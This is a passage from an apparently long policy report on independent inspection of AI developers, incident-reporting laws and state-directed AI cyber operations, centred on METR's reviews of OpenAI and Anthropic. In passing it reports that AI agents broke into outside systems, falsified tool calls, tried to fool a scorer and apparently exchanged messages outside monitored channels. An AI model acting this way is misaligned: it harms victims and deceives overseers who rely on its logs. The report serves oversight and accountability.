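The 27 June alert at OpenAI fell within the dates the inspection formally covered, but the inspection's terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and investigation. The inspectors therefore could not judge the decision to let the run continue. They also could not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the extent of the damage.

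They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. They also couldn't query the research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too, so they couldn't run the kind of replay experiments that changed Anthropic's account of its incidents.

A commenter on METR's post on the forum LessWrong objected to this, and also to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack it had taken part in. The commenter argued that the method would have failed completely if the models really had been scheming together. Another replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the first data proved inadequate. OpenAI did cooperate within the terms, but an investigation of possible deception needs at least one analyst, human or machine, with no connection to the models involved.

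Anthropic's agreement is broader on every point in the table, but the access it promises has not yet produced a finding. Eight weeks from the agreement's announcement on 9 September ended on 4 November. METR published a report the next day, but it was about research speed. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says METR's investigation of hacking incidents is separate.

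In October, Anthropic also gave METR a standing role that doesn't depend on an incident. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls it "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

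Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. Those in its lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier. Anthropic is also in early talks to bring in Hugging Face, which has been a victim of another developer's agents, as an evaluator.

### What an inspector chosen by the developer can establish

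An outside inspector can contradict the company that gave it access. METR reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and it reported falsified tool calls in the transcripts. An inspector can also run its own tests instead of relying only on what the developer supplies, and the developer can't easily choose the results in advance. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

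Showing that nothing else happened is much harder for this kind of inspector. METR's terms at OpenAI excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. A group with no such agreement linked OpenAI's agents to the RubyGems attack.

METR's completeness check at OpenAI had a similar limit, because OpenAI had supplied both the transcripts and the messages that METR traced to them. The check couldn't reveal a channel that neither dataset covered. METR did find signs that agents had exchanged a small share of their communications elsewhere.

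When a developer can veto a report, readers also can't tell whether it has suppressed other reviews, even if it never has. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms that let Anthropic block publication. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions. That is reassuring about their review, but it doesn't rule out that a company has suppressed reviews by others.

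METR has some protection from pressure. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. But it still needs developers to invite it back. To its credit, METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies influenced the design of the exercise, including a "silent exit" option for participants. This is good evidence that dependence on developers can affect outside inspection.

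METR's position has improved since its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that those projects were not audits, because confidentiality agreements covered all the work and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR now usually publishes a statement that describes the redactions and says whether they affected its conclusions.

Inspections would be better if someone other than the developer chose the inspector and the questions. After a serious incident, a regulator could appoint the inspector from an approved list, and the victim could add questions. The developer would supply its inventory of runs and could not restrict the dates it covered. If the developer had already deposited fingerprints of its logs, the inspector could also check whether anyone had edited the logs since.

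Inspection spreads secrets to another organisation, which then becomes a target. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys and used a large amount of credit. In May, others probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, and has increased its spending on security.

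METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions suggest that an inspector can handle a developer's secrets responsibly, but they are also a reason to have a few well-protected inspectors rather than give many small groups full access.

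### Reporting laws and the unreleased model

The main reporting rules were written largely for disasters. The table lists the reporting triggers that come closest to covering a break-in by an unreleased model.

| Rule | In force | Closest trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Injury or death after loss of control; catastrophic harm; or certain deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
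| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Largely follows California's | 72 hours | The state |
| EU code of practice | Since August 2025, for companies that signed it | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement, or 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office |

SB 53 doesn't exempt a model merely because it is unreleased. But it sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The intrusion at Hugging Face hurt nobody and caused far less damage than that.

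The deception trigger is the most likely to apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to draw out such deception are exempt, but ExploitGym was not one of them, and its agents tried to fool the scorer. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not a safety control, or that the deception showed no materially greater catastrophic risk. If the trigger applied and the 15-day reporting period ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August to report.

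Claude Opus 4.7's attack probably falls outside SB 53 because it injured nobody and the model didn't deceive Anthropic to carry it out. New York's Act sets a shorter deadline, but that wouldn't help the victims of a similar attack unless the incident triggered the Act's reporting requirement. Illinois' SB 315 and other state measures can be judged by whether they require a developer to report a break-in that injures nobody.

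The EU code comes closer, since it mentions cyberattacks directly. It is weaker on unreleased models, because the AI Act, which the code helps companies to follow, exempts research and testing before release. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model behind most of the July attack. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI's duty to report might therefore have depended on that model, even though it played the smallest part in the attack.

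Under all three rules, the report goes to a government and not to the victim. Data protection law doesn't fully close this gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation normally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to its regulator, but the 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach, and two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing.

A better rule would require a developer to notify the owner of any outside system within 72 hours of finding good evidence that its agent had entered the system without permission. The rule would apply whether or not the model had been released and whether or not anyone had been injured. OpenAI and Anthropic roughly met that deadline in the Hugging Face incident and the first group of Anthropic incidents, so it can't be very burdensome.

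The main objection is that a developer could avoid the duty by not searching its transcripts. METR has raised a similar worry about disclosure rules in general, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. The rule would therefore also need to require the developer to regularly search the transcripts of all runs with reduced safeguards.

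Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its promise of outside auditors goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require an audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a victim couldn't rely on it to demand an answer. Its practical value depends on whether the auditors may publish a finding that a company dislikes.

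### When a state directs the operation

Governments can authorise break-ins that would be crimes for anyone else. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by American agencies. The state's authority takes the place of the target owner's consent. The target list and the log may both be classified.

Bearman (2026), in *AI-Cyber Operations*, presents partnerships between government and industry as a new frontier, and argues that American leadership in this field requires both sides to create safeguards. The practical case for such partnerships is that developers have the strongest models and know how they fail, while agencies have legal powers and know their targets. An agency that ran a model without the developer's help might lose the monitors that could detect an AI agent straying from its task.

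In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as their public release. Very few outsiders could notice a mistake in a classified operation. The public evidence doesn't show how often agencies use AI agents or how well they control them, so neither the benefits nor the dangers can be measured yet.

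An operation can be kept secret from the public and still be independently approved. In Britain, when an intelligence agency needs a warrant to hack into equipment, a minister and then a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must normally approve it. American law requires the defence secretary to notify congressional committees within 48 hours after certain sensitive military cyber operations. An AI agent that can do serious damage in an hour needs a check before it acts, as in the British system.

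The same fields that Tarn Labs filled in would suit a classified authorisation. An official would sign for the targets, limits and expiry date, and someone outside the chain of command would hold the fingerprints of the log. The agency would have to name its own duty officer with the power to stop the agent, because the developer might not know the target and so couldn't recognise an action outside the scope.

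The hardest case is when a state's agent strays into an uninvolved system, such as a hospital's server, on its way to a military target. The hospital needs to change its passwords, but telling it who broke in could expose the operation. A national cybersecurity agency could warn the hospital about the stolen passwords without naming the intruder, and a cleared inspector could later check that the warning went out. The developer should also prepare a truthful answer in case the hospital asks whether one of the developer's agents was responsible. It can say that it can't comment on government work, but it should not falsely deny responsibility.
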